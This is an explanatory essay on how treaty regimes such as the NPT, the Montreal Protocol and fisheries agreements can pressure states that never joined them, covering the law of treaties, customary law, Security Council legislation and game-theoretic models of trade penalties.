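# Enforcing Global Risk Regimes Against States That Never Joined Them

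## States outside a treaty and the rule that it cannot bind them

A global risk regime is a treaty meant to limit a danger that crosses borders, together with the institutions that run it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI follow much the same pattern.

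All global risk regimes are vulnerable to states that stay out, because joining is voluntary, the danger crosses borders, and one outside state can sometimes undo much of what the members achieve. Governments have used trade bans, technology embargoes, ship seizures and air strikes to stop activities that a regime exists to prevent. Whether they may do so to a state that never joined depends first on the old rule that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and on how much that rule covers.

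### Four kinds of outsider

A party is a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Every other state is a non-party, which lawyers call a "third state". Some non-parties make no difference to a regime. A hold-out is a non-party whose absence weakens the regime, and hold-outs stay outside for different reasons.

A free rider enjoys the benefits of a regime without sharing its burdens. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1983, for example, exporting members accepted quotas. An exporter outside the agreement could sell as much as it liked, at a price those quotas helped to keep up.

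A principled objector stays out of a treaty because it rejects the terms. India has long called the NPT discriminatory because the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967. An old membership list from the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, names India, Israel and Pakistan as the three states that never joined. The treaty's restrictions did not bind any of them, but that does not mean they stayed out for the same reason.

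Some states join a treaty and then leave. Article X of the NPT allows a member to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests, on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the US State Department holds that North Korea was already violating the treaty by then, and the Acronym Institute still includes it in its total of 189 members. Under Article 43 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work, a state that withdraws keeps any duty that international law imposes on it independently of the treaty.

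Other states want to join but cannot. The Acronym Institute's total leaves out Taiwan, whose statehood most governments do not recognise. The problem was much larger during the Cold War, when rival governments claimed to represent China, Germany, Korea and Vietnam. Delegates at the Vienna conference that produced the Convention argued over whether every state has a right to take part in treaties of general concern. Schweisfurth (1985), in *International Treaties and Third States*, concluded that no such right exists. He wrote that the capacity to make treaties does not entitle a state to join a particular treaty, just as the capacity to marry does not entitle anyone to a particular spouse. Sovereign equality does not help the applicant much either, because the existing members are also sovereign and may decline. If the duty of states to cooperate forced members to admit everyone, it would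 also force everyone to join, which no government accepts. He allowed one exception for regimes covering a particular territory, such as the Panama Canal, which need the participation of the state that owns the territory.

States' reasons for staying outside a treaty can overlap. India objects to the NPT's terms, but it also could not join as a recognised nuclear-weapon state if it wanted to. The reason still matters to anyone considering pressure, because a free rider can escape a penalty that ends on joining, while a state that the members refuse to admit cannot.

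A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is not yet a party, but under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

### What the rule forbids

The rule is known as *pacta tertiis*, short for a Roman-law maxim that agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without its consent.

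The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), the UN expert body's text from which the Convention grew, traces the maxim to Roman contract law but bases its application between states on their sovereignty and independence. If a group of states could legislate for others by signing a treaty among themselves, the others would no longer be their equals. The rule's strictness also had political causes. Rozakis (1975), in *Treaties and Third States*, described Western jurists as fairly relaxed about rules that bind a state without its individual consent, while newly independent and socialist countries insisted on consent. Those countries won most of the argument. Rozakis called Article 34 a "safety valve" against unwanted obligations.

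Articles 35 and 36 require different kinds of consent. Under Article 35, a treaty provision creates a duty for a third state only if the parties intend it to and the third state accepts the duty expressly and in writing. Neither silence nor complying with the treaty for a while counts as acceptance.

A dispute between France and Switzerland shows how closely courts read a state's acceptance of a provision in a treaty it never joined. France argued that Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles had abolished the customs-free zones around Geneva. Switzerland was not a party to the treaty, but in a 1919 note to France it had acquiesced in the article on conditions, one of which was that its consent did not extend to ending the zones. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court, held that the article bound Switzerland only to the extent set out in the note. The International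 Law Commission used the case to illustrate that an outside state's duty rests on a side agreement between it and the parties. Accepting one provision does not bind the state to the rest of the treaty.

The parties must again intend to confer a right, but the third state's assent is presumed until it indicates otherwise. Some of the Commission's members thought that the treaty creates the right at once and the third state may disclaim it, while others thought that the treaty merely offers the right. They agreed that the difference mattered little in practice, because the state is free to refuse the right either way. Consent mainly protects states from duties, and the Commission was unanimous that a treaty never creates duties for a non-party by its own force.

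Under Article 37 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, changing a duty that a state outside the treaty has accepted requires the consent of both the parties and that state, unless they agreed otherwise. The parties also need that state's consent to revoke a right they gave it, if they meant the right to be irrevocable without such consent.

A treaty can greatly benefit an outsider without giving it any right, since a right arises only when the parties intend one. A steadier coffee price and a thicker ozone layer are examples of such benefits. Members that find a way to withhold them from a free rider therefore take away nothing that the treaty entitled it to.

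Several Soviet jurists argued for an exception that would have suited global risk regimes. They held that the NPT and the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests bind every state, because the treaties matter so much to world peace and fail in their purpose unless all states observe them. Schweisfurth accepted both premises as reasons for wanting such a rule but denied that they could explain a legal obligation, and he could cite another Soviet author, Talalaev, in support. He seems right, because if importance were enough, the members of any treaty could bind the world by declaring their subject vital, and the states with the least say in the drafting would be the most exposed.

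States outside a treaty can still acquire similar duties in two recognised ways, though neither makes the treaty itself bind them. A treaty rule can become customary law, and the Security Council can impose duties on all UN members.

### Obliging an outsider and disadvantaging it

The *pacta tertiis* rule protects an outsider's legal position but not its interests, and Schweisfurth built his account on that difference. Military alliances worsen the security of the states they are aimed at, and customs agreements reduce other countries' exports. An injured state may protest, as the Soviet Union did in 1951 when Turkey was about to join NATO, but it has no legal means of opposing a treaty that harms only its interests.

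A treaty cannot bind a state outside it, but it can require its members to treat that state less favorably. Article 45 of the coffee agreement obliged each member to limit its imports from non-member countries whenever quotas were in effect. The duty fell only on members, so an outside exporter that shipped more coffee broke no rule and owed no compensation, though its largest markets were partly closed to it. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties works the same way.

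Most limits on the members' freedom come from other law. If a member has already promised the outsider something in an earlier treaty, such as taxing its goods no more heavily than anyone else's, that promise still binds the member. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, when one state is party to both treaties and the other to only one, the treaty they share governs relations between them. Schweisfurth noted that the later treaty is valid, but that making it may still be a wrongful act towards the state that received the earlier promise, which can then claim redress. Members that ban trade with outsiders must therefore take account of every trade agreement they have signed.

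The distinction is also less clear than the coffee case suggests. MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, requires members to treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than their own. A ship from a non-party must therefore meet the convention's standards to use a member's port. A shipowner who trades with members will comply much as if the flag state had consented to the convention, although it has not. *Article 34* (Proelss 2018), a commentary on the provision, records the disagreement over such clauses. Handl argues that the effect comes from the flag state's own choices and not from the treaty. Thienel speaks of "indirect obligations" and admits that they are hard to tell apart from the obligations that Article 34 rules out.

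Handl has the stronger legal argument, because a port belongs to the state that runs it and a foreign ship has no general right to enter on its own terms. But this doesn't settle how free a non-member is to refuse the members' terms. A country that sends a tenth of its exports to members can withstand losing that market far more easily than one that sends nine tenths. The law treats the two countries alike, and whether that is ethical is a separate question.

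### Forms of pressure, from mild to severe

Members' mildest option is to withhold benefits they control, such as technical help, shared data, funding or a vote on the rules. General international law does not require states to give one another these benefits, so an outsider has no legal complaint unless another agreement entitles it to them.

Bans on trade with non-parties go further, because they interrupt existing business. They usually cover the goods the regime regulates, or products containing them, and their legality depends mostly on members' other trade commitments. Refusing to supply sensitive goods, such as nuclear fuel or reactor parts, goes about as far.

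Sanctions such as asset freezes, exclusion of banks from payment systems, and general embargoes extend the pressure from the regime's subject to the outsider's wider economy. Here the *pacta tertiis* rule begins to limit members, though indirectly. International law allows a state injured by a breach to respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. A non-party has not breached the treaty, so members cannot take countermeasures against it merely for staying out. They must limit themselves to measures that are already lawful, establish that the outsider has broken some other rule, or obtain a Security Council decision.

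Seizure means physically taking hold of ships or cargo. On the high seas, only the flag state normally has jurisdiction over a ship, so stopping a non-party's vessel there requires that state's consent, a specific exception or the UN Security Council's authority. A state has far more freedom to act against ships in its own ports.

Force, such as air strikes, a blockade or an invasion, comes last. The UN Charter governs its use, regardless of which states have joined which regime.

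### The Charter's basic rules on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to use force, or threaten to use it, against another country's territory or political independence. Because the rule covers "any state," a country that refuses to join the NPT, or any other treaty, keeps the same protection as a country that joined.

Article 51 is one of two exceptions to the UN Charter's ban on force. It preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Lawyers disagree over whether this covers pre-emptive force, used against an attack that is about to happen. Preventive force, used against a danger that may arise later, is much harder to reconcile with the text, and force against a weapons programme years from completion would usually be preventive.

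The other exception is Chapter VII of the UN Charter. If the Security Council finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order measures short of force, including a complete interruption of trade, and it can authorise military action. A decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. A UN member that stays out of a particular treaty has therefore consented to the Council's powers, though not to the treaty. Article 2(6) also directs the UN to ensure that non-members respect the Charter's principles as far as peace requires. Schweisfurth read this as a duty on the UN alone, but the question has little practical importance now that almost every state is a member.

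### Who was a party

Discussions of enforcing non-proliferation by force often cite Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel was outside the NPT, but both of the states it bombed were parties. Iraq ratified the treaty on 29 October 1969, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and Syria did so on 24 September of the same year, according to an early IAEA list of ratifications. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970. Both states also had safeguards agreements before the raids. Iraq's dates from 1972, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, and Syria's from 1992, according to the same organisation's profile *Syrian Arab Republic*.

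Iran ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in February 1970 and was still a member when Israel and the United States attacked it on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, left open whether Iran would quit the treaty. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* (2026) reports that the question was on parliament's agenda by 4 October. The attack may yet lead Iran to leave the treaty.

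The best-known strikes on nuclear programmes are therefore not cases of coercing states that never joined. They are relevant to whether bombing stops a weapons programme, but much less relevant than the trade and supply cases to what members may do to an outsider.

| Case | Treaty | Was the target a party? | Were those applying the pressure parties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import limits on outside coffee exporters, under the 1983 agreement | International Coffee Agreement | No | Yes |
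| Port rules for ships from non-parties | MARPOL | No | Yes |
| Limits on nuclear supplies to India and Pakistan | NPT | No, neither ever joined | Mostly |
| UN sanctions on North Korea, from 2006 | NPT | Disputed since its 2003 withdrawal | The Security Council acted; its five permanent members were all parties |
| Bombing of Iraq's reactor, 1981 | NPT | Yes | No (Israel) |
| Bombing of Syria's reactor, 2007 | NPT | Yes | No (Israel) |
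| Attack on Iran, February 2026 | NPT | Yes | United States yes, Israel no |

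## How international rules reach states that never agreed to them

A state that never joins a treaty may still have to obey a rule written in it, because the same rule can also exist in customary law or in an order of the UN Security Council. Lawyers have argued for other routes, and one fisheries treaty is designed to achieve a similar result by controlling who may fish. All of these routes require less than the written consent specified in Article 35 of the Vienna Convention, and most leave a determined state some way to avoid the rule.

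### Custom and the persistent objector

Customary international law consists of practices that states generally follow and accept as law. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention confirms that a treaty rule can bind an outsider once it has become custom. The duty then comes from custom, even though the treaty supplied the wording. Schweisfurth gave the example of a treaty in which one country cedes territory to another. Every other state must then respect the new owner's jurisdiction there, even without approving the transfer, because custom already obliges states to respect whoever lawfully governs a territory.

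Turning a treaty's own rule into custom is much harder. In 1969 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, had to decide how to divide the North Sea seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands relied on a 1958 convention that drew such boundaries at equal distances from each coast. West Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it, so Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the method had become custom. The Court accepted that a treaty rule can become custom, even within a few years, but only if it is general enough to serve as law for everyone. Participation in the treaty must be very widespread and include the states that the rule specially affects. States must also follow the rule extensively and almost uniformly, in a way that shows they think the law requires it. The equidistance rule did not meet the Court's conditions. More than half of the states whose practice the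 Danes and Dutch cited had joined the convention or soon would, so they may only have been following the treaty.

The American jurist Richard Baxter pointed out a paradox in 1970. As more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside whose behaviour could prove that its rules exist apart from it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has this problem because almost every state has joined it. It also gives different duties to different states, which makes it a poor basis for a general rule, and the states with the strongest interest in staying out have done so. In its 1986 judgment on US support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that international law has no rules limiting a sovereign state's armaments except those the state has accepted.

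A state can also escape a custom by opposing it early. In 1949 Britain went to the Court to challenge the lines Norway had drawn to reserve coastal waters for its own fishermen, relying partly on a supposed ten-mile limit on the width of enclosed bays. In 1951 the Court doubted that the limit was general law, and added that it would not apply to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed its use on the Norwegian coast. Lawyers call a state that opposes a rule in this way a persistent objector. The International Law Commission restated the conditions in 2018. The state must object while the rule is forming, make the objection clear to other states, and maintain it.

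Under customary law, unlike under Article 35, a state's silence counts against it. Rozakis quotes the treaty scholar Holloway, who thought that the law presumes acceptance of a general custom, since a state may not have existed when the custom formed or may have had no activity in that field. A country that gained independence in 1960 therefore inherited rules it had no chance to oppose. India, by contrast, has rejected the NPT's terms since the negotiations of the 1960s. If a customary ban on acquiring nuclear weapons ever emerged, India would have about as good a claim as any state to be a persistent objector. The persistent objector exception is thus most useful to the hold-outs that most worry a regime's members.

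### Peremptory norms

A state cannot exempt itself from a peremptory norm by objecting to it. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention defines such a norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. At the Vienna conference, the chairman of the drafting committee explained that acceptance by a very large majority was enough, so one state could not block a norm by refusing to recognise it.

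Few rules are peremptory norms, which bind every state and override any conflicting treaty. The International Law Commission's 2022 list, which does not claim to be complete, includes the bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid, as well as the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination. It does not include a ban on possessing nuclear weapons, and such a ban seems unlikely to be added while the five permanent members of the Security Council keep theirs. The ban on aggression also protects states that refuse to join a regime. If the regime's members agreed to invade any state that refused, Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would make their agreement void.

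A peremptory norm does not by itself give an international court jurisdiction over a state. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo tried to sue Rwanda for genocide, although Rwanda had refused to accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention. In 2006 the Court agreed that the ban on genocide is peremptory but ruled that it could not hear the case.

### Treaties said to bind the world

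Some jurists have argued that certain treaties create an "objective regime", a legal order valid for all states. According to Rozakis, they had in mind treaties on communications and those founding international organisations, among others. One example is Russia's 1856 treaty promise to Britain and France not to fortify the Åland Islands in the Baltic. In 1920 a commission of jurists advising the League of Nations found that Sweden could insist on the promise although it was not a party to the treaty, and that Finland, which then held the islands, had to keep it.

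The difficulty is that great powers drew up most such settlements and could present their own interests as everyone's. In 1964 Humphrey Waldock, who was preparing the International Law Commission's articles on treaties, proposed a compromise under which a state that did not protest within a set number of years would count as having accepted the regime. The Commission dropped the proposal because it thought states would not then accept anything beyond rights granted to states generally and custom.

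Defenders of the idea often cite the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserves the continent for peaceful use, bans nuclear explosions there and freezes territorial claims. Article X requires each party to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, so that no one acts against the treaty's principles. This covers acts by outsiders, but only the parties have the duty. It is also unclear whether the treaty meets Schweisfurth's condition for a territorial regime, that the sovereign of the territory must take part. All seven states that claim parts of Antarctica are parties, but the United States and Russia recognise none of the claims, and one large sector has no claimant.

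Practice also gives the theory little support. India sent an expedition to Antarctica in the southern summer of 1981–82 without having joined the Antarctic Treaty. The parties responded by admitting India, which acceded in August 1983 and within weeks had consultative status, giving it a say in decisions. Malaysia attacked the treaty in the UN General Assembly through the 1980s as the arrangement of a privileged few, and joined only in 2011. Other outsiders have kept to the main rules, but few had the means or any reason to break them.

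The UN Charter is a treaty, but some writers, including Detter as cited by Rozakis, thought that Article 2(6), on states outside the UN, bound those states directly. In 1966 the Security Council ordered sanctions against the white-minority government of Rhodesia and urged non-members to act in line with the Charter's principles. Switzerland, which did not join the UN until 2002, replied that as a neutral state it could not submit to mandatory sanctions. It then limited its trade with Rhodesia to the usual level on its own authority, which gave the Council part of the cooperation it wanted but did not establish that Switzerland was obliged to cooperate.

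### Access in exchange for obedience

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 is meant to reach states that have not consented to it by setting conditions on the use of a shared resource. It covers fish that move between national waters and the high seas, for which regional organisations set catch limits. Article 8(4) gives access to the fishery only to states that belong to the relevant organisation or agree to apply its measures. Under Article 17, a state that does neither still has a duty to cooperate in conservation and must not authorise its ships to fish for those stocks. Members may act to deter ships that undermine the limits, as long as their measures comply with the Agreement and with international law.

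A state that has ratified the Agreement has accepted these consequences in advance, even if it belongs to no regional organisation. The case against a state outside both must rest on older law. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets all states fish on the high seas but requires them to cooperate in conserving the stocks, and many lawyers regard that duty as customary law. On this view, the Agreement only spells out what cooperation means, and a fleet that takes the fish members have agreed not to catch is already breaking the law.

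The argument is strong against a fleet that observes no limits, but weaker against a state that offers to cooperate and rejects only the particular quotas, because a duty to cooperate does not go as far as a duty to accept terms that others have fixed. Established fishing nations can also set quotas that leave a newcomer almost nothing. Article 8(3) partly addresses this by letting states with a "real interest" in a fishery join the organisation that runs it.

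### The Security Council as lawmaker

The UN Security Council can impose rules on a state that has not joined a particular treaty, because the Council's decisions bind every UN member. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the duty to obey those decisions also overrides members' obligations under other treaties. In 1992, Libya invoked an aviation-security convention against a Council resolution on the Lockerbie bombing, and the International Court of Justice took the preliminary view that the resolution prevailed.

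For decades the UN Security Council gave orders about particular crises, and it has used the same power against individual nuclear hold-outs, including North Korea. In *The Security Council as World Legislature*, Talmon (2005) identified a newer kind of resolution that imposes general duties on all states, usually without a time limit, much as a statute does. Resolution 1373, which the Council passed unanimously on 28 September 2001 after the September 11 attacks, is of this kind. It required states to freeze the assets of anyone who commits or supports terrorist acts, whereas Resolution 1390 covered Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida, the Taliban and their associates. Several provisions of Resolution 1373 nearly copied a 1999 convention on terrorist financing that was not yet in force, so rules that governments had been free to accept or refuse became binding on all UN members.

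Resolution 1540 followed on 28 April 2004. It requires all states not to support non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. States must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts, secure related materials and control their export. The resolution does not forbid states to own these weapons, and it does not change the rights and duties of NPT members. India could therefore keep its arsenal but had to secure it against non-state actors.

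Governments had welcomed resolution 1373. Talmon notes that 37 states spoke about it in a Council debate in January 2002, and none objected to the Council making law. Resolution 1540 got a cooler reception. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute for peace research, records that a small circle of states negotiated the text and that the Council held an open meeting only after other members asked for one. Most speakers supported the aim, but most also had reservations about the method. India complained that the Council was legislating more and more often, and Egypt denied that the Council had any legislative authority. Pakistan, a Council member at the time, objected to obligations that "Governments and sovereign legislatures have not freely accepted", but voted for the text.

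These critics have a serious legal argument. The Charter gives the Council power over threats to the peace, which can be read to mean specific emergencies, and leaves the development of international law to the General Assembly and to treaties. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal stated that the UN has no legislature. But the same chamber accepted that the Council can make binding decisions under Chapter VII, and the Charter does not require a threat to come from a named country. The Council had already described the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to peace in 1992. The legal power therefore probably exists, but it is awkward because the votes of fifteen governments bound 176 others in 2004, and no such law can pass against a permanent member's wishes.

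The Security Council's power to legislate can also work in an outsider's favour. Talmon counted four legislative resolutions by 2004. In two of them, the Council asked the International Criminal Court to wait twelve months before pursuing cases against UN peacekeeping personnel whose states had not joined the court.

The Council has been careful not to force states into treaties. The US delegate promised that states outside the non-proliferation treaties "will not be forced, through this draft resolution, to adopt them". Talmon points out that even after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War in 1991, the Council only invited it to ratify the ban on biological weapons. The Council also relies on governments to carry out its laws, and Chesterman (2004) observed in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that they can refuse. Ahlström found that many states missed the deadline for reporting on resolution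 1540, and that the reports that did arrive suggested it had little effect on national law. Two of the resolution's critics did act, however. Pakistan passed a new export-control law in 2004 and India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005, though the exposure of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network would have pushed Pakistan to act anyway.

### Has consent decayed?

By the 2000s many scholars expected lawmaking without consent to spread, because global problems need common policies and any state can refuse a treaty. They expected strong international institutions to decide by majority. Krisch (2014) tested this prediction in *The Decay of Consent* by examining competition law, climate change and terrorist financing. He found that international law still relied in large part on consent, but that governments increasingly bypassed that law through informal bodies and unilateral measures,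 where consent matters less and powerful states lead more openly.

In competition law, the United States has acted unilaterally. Since a 1945 judgment against the aluminium company Alcoa, US courts have applied American law to foreign cartels that affect the US market, while talks on global competition rules failed. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments set up in 1989 without a founding treaty, writes standards on terrorist financing and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks grow wary of those countries, so governments with no seat in the group change their laws.

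The legal routes mostly support Krisch's account. The drafters of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties refused to recognise objective regimes, customary law exempts persistent objectors, and peremptory norms cover only the gravest wrongs. Security Council legislation departs most clearly from consent, but it has remained fairly rare. Hou (2023) counts resolutions on migrant smuggling as well as those on terrorism and weapons. Even these resolutions rest on the consent each state gave when it joined the UN. The Fish Stocks Agreement fits Krisch's account less well, because governments wrote the pressure on outsiders into that treaty instead of going around treaty law.

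Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in a comment on Krisch's article, doubted that states had given much real consent in the first place. They quoted the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compared most states' consent to treaties with the consent people give when they upgrade a computer's operating system. The comparison is fair for a small country presented with a finished text, but it is a poor one for India, which has refused to join the NPT. Like India, the hold-outs that can do a regime the most damage are often strong enough to refuse.

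## Why states stay out, and how a penalty can change their choice

International law lets states refuse most treaties, so members that want a state to join usually have to make staying out less attractive. Economists use small numerical models to study when this works. The models deal with public goods, such as a thick ozone layer, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped provide them.

### Ten states without a penalty

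Suppose ten identical states are each deciding whether to give up a harmful activity. A state that gives it up loses 6 units, but every state, itself included, gains 1. If all ten give it up, each gains 10 and loses 6, for a net gain of 4. If only one does, it gains 1 and loses 6, for a net loss of 5.

Restraint also leaves a state 5 worse off when the other nine restrain, because it ends up with 4 if it joins them and 9 if it stays out and benefits from their restraint. Since staying out is better by 5 whatever the others do, no state restrains and each ends up with 0, although all would prefer the 4 they would get if everyone restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

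Large states keep more of the benefit of their own restraint than small ones do. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus applied this to carbon prices, which are charges on each ton of carbon dioxide emitted. A country that considers only its own interest sets a price equal to its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a ton. If the world had ten equal countries, the average price would be 10% of the level that is best for the world, and with countries' actual sizes it is about 12%.

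Voluntary groups do only slightly better. Two countries gain by acting together. But as the group grows, its members commit to deeper cuts, and each has more to gain by leaving. In Nordhaus's version with identical countries, only groups of two or three hold together, no matter how many countries there are.

### Adding a trade ban

Now suppose the states that restrain form a treaty and stop trading the harmful goods with states outside it. An outsider then loses 1 for each member, while a member loses only 0.5 for each outsider because it is giving up those goods anyway.

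Take a state that is deciding when k others are already members. If it joins, it receives k + 1 from everyone's restraint, pays 6, and loses 0.5 for each of the 9 − k states still outside. If it stays out, it receives k from the members' restraint but loses k in trade, which leaves it with 0. Joining therefore pays when

k > 5 + 0.5(9 − k)

The left side is the trade loss that the state avoids by joining. The right side is the net cost of its own restraint plus the trade it gives up with the remaining outsiders. The condition holds when k is above 6⅓, so the state does better by joining once there are seven other members.

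| Other members (k) | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 |

The situation is stable when no state has joined or when every state has. If nobody is in, the first state to join would lose 9.5. If everybody is in, a state that left would go from 4 to 0. The tipping point is seven members. With six or fewer, each member does better by leaving, so membership falls to zero. With eight or more, each outsider does better by joining, so membership grows until every state is in. At exactly seven, a member would gain by leaving because it has only six partners, while an outsider would gain by joining because it would have seven, so the result depends on who moves first.

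The position of the tipping point depends on the size of each loss. Suppose there are N states, restraint costs c and gives every state b, an outsider loses p for each member, and a member loses q for each outsider. Joining pays when

k(p + q) > c − b + q(N − 1)

A harsher penalty p lowers the tipping point, and a heavier burden of restraint raises it. If that burden were 8 instead of 6, a state would need eight other members before it was better off joining. If it were 10, no number of members would be enough.

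The economist Scott Barrett has done much of the research on such penalties. As presented in lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021), his 2016 model of the Montreal Protocol has almost the same structure, but both sides lose equally when a trading link breaks. With equal losses, the tipping point is always more than half of the other states.

A trade ban thus turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, concluded that this is the best that linking trade to a public good can achieve. The ban can fail even when every state would like it to succeed. If only five of the ten states launched the treaty, each of the five would lose 3.5 and no other state would join.

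Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, proposed a remedy: a clause that brings the treaty into force only when enough states have ratified it. If the threshold is eight, no state can lose by ratifying, because it gives up nothing until the eighth ratification, after which every member gains at least 1. The last two states then join to escape the trade ban, so no trade is restricted. A threshold of five would bring into force a treaty that its own members wanted to leave. Members can also pay reluctant states to join, as they do through the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries.

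### A private prize for staying out

So far an outsider has gained only by avoiding the cost of restraint. Some governments want the forbidden activity for its own sake. Let v be the value of this private prize, which a state keeps only if it stays out. Joining then pays when

k > 5 + v + 0.5(9 − k)

The last hold-out faces nine members and no other outsiders, so k is 9. It joins only if v is below 4. If v is above 4, the ban fails even though every other state is applying it.

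For refrigerants, v is close to zero. Governments want cold food and air conditioning, and they have no particular reason to keep using chemicals that damage ozone once substitutes are available. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) added that the companies making the old chemicals were also the best placed to make the new ones, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. For nuclear weapons, v can be much higher. A government that faces a nuclear-armed rival may believe that a bomb protects its country from invasion, and few trade losses would be as bad as an invasion.

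A regime can survive some hold-outs of this kind. Suppose one of the ten states has a prize of 5. It gets 5 outside and would get only 4 inside, so it stays out, and the other nine keep the treaty because each still gains 2.5. With two such states outside, the remaining eight gain 1 each. With three, the remaining seven lose 0.5 each, and the treaty collapses. The damage from each additional hold-out may therefore look manageable until one more ends the treaty.

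Members could try a harsher penalty. If an outsider lost 2 for each member instead of 1, the last hold-out would join for any prize below 13. But members cannot take away more than the trade is worth to the outsider, and they must be willing to impose the penalty.

### Whether members would carry out the threat

A ban hurts the states that impose it. In the example, each member loses 0.5 for every outsider. Once a state has made clear that it will never join, the members might do better to drop the ban and resume trading. A hold-out that expects this has no reason to fear the ban.

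Barrett found that leakage, the shift of a restricted activity to states without restrictions, gives members a reason to follow through on a trade ban. If members close their own factories and import the same goods from outsiders, they lose the industry and the pollution continues. Suppose that, with trade open, every member loses 0.8 from leakage to each outsider. A member loses only 0.5 from a ban that stops the leakage, so it will keep the ban. If it lost only 0.3 from leakage, it would rather lift the ban.

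The Montreal Protocol's trade ban fits this condition well because it covers ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them, the goods through which leakage would occur. Barrett wrote in 2008 that members had never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat alone had changed states' behaviour. His explanation is plausible, but a threat that was never carried out is not evidence of how firmly members would have kept to it.

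Barrett also warned that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe. Cutting off all trade with a hold-out would hurt it far more than a ban on refrigerants, but it would also hurt the members far more without preventing much more leakage. Members are therefore most tempted to abandon the penalty they would need against a state that gains a lot by staying out. They might still accept those losses if they feared that state's weapons enough, but then fear would have to make the threat credible, as the prevention of leakage does for ozone.

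The penalty must also reach members that cheat, since a state could otherwise join to escape the ban and keep cheating. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, a country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. Barrett pointed out that the country would help negotiate its own next limit, and could insist on one generous enough to cancel the penalty. The Montreal Protocol allows members to suspend a persistent violator's trading privileges, but Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo noted in *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers* (2022) that members had never done so.

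Trade agreements are easier to enforce. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on American goods chosen for their political sensitivity, including Florida citrus, and President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to start. Barrett observed that such retaliation harms only its target. Nordhaus based his climate club on a similar idea.

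### Nordhaus's climate club

Members of Nordhaus's club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join. The threat is credible because members profit from imposing a small tariff, not because of leakage. A large importer that taxes foreign goods buys less of them, which lowers the price that foreign sellers can charge. As long as the tariff is small, this gain exceeds the harm from lost trade.

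Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton with tariffs from 0 to 10%. For each version, a computer started with a set of members and switched regions in or out at random. It kept a change when every region that had switched was better off. The search ended when no group of regions could gain by switching.

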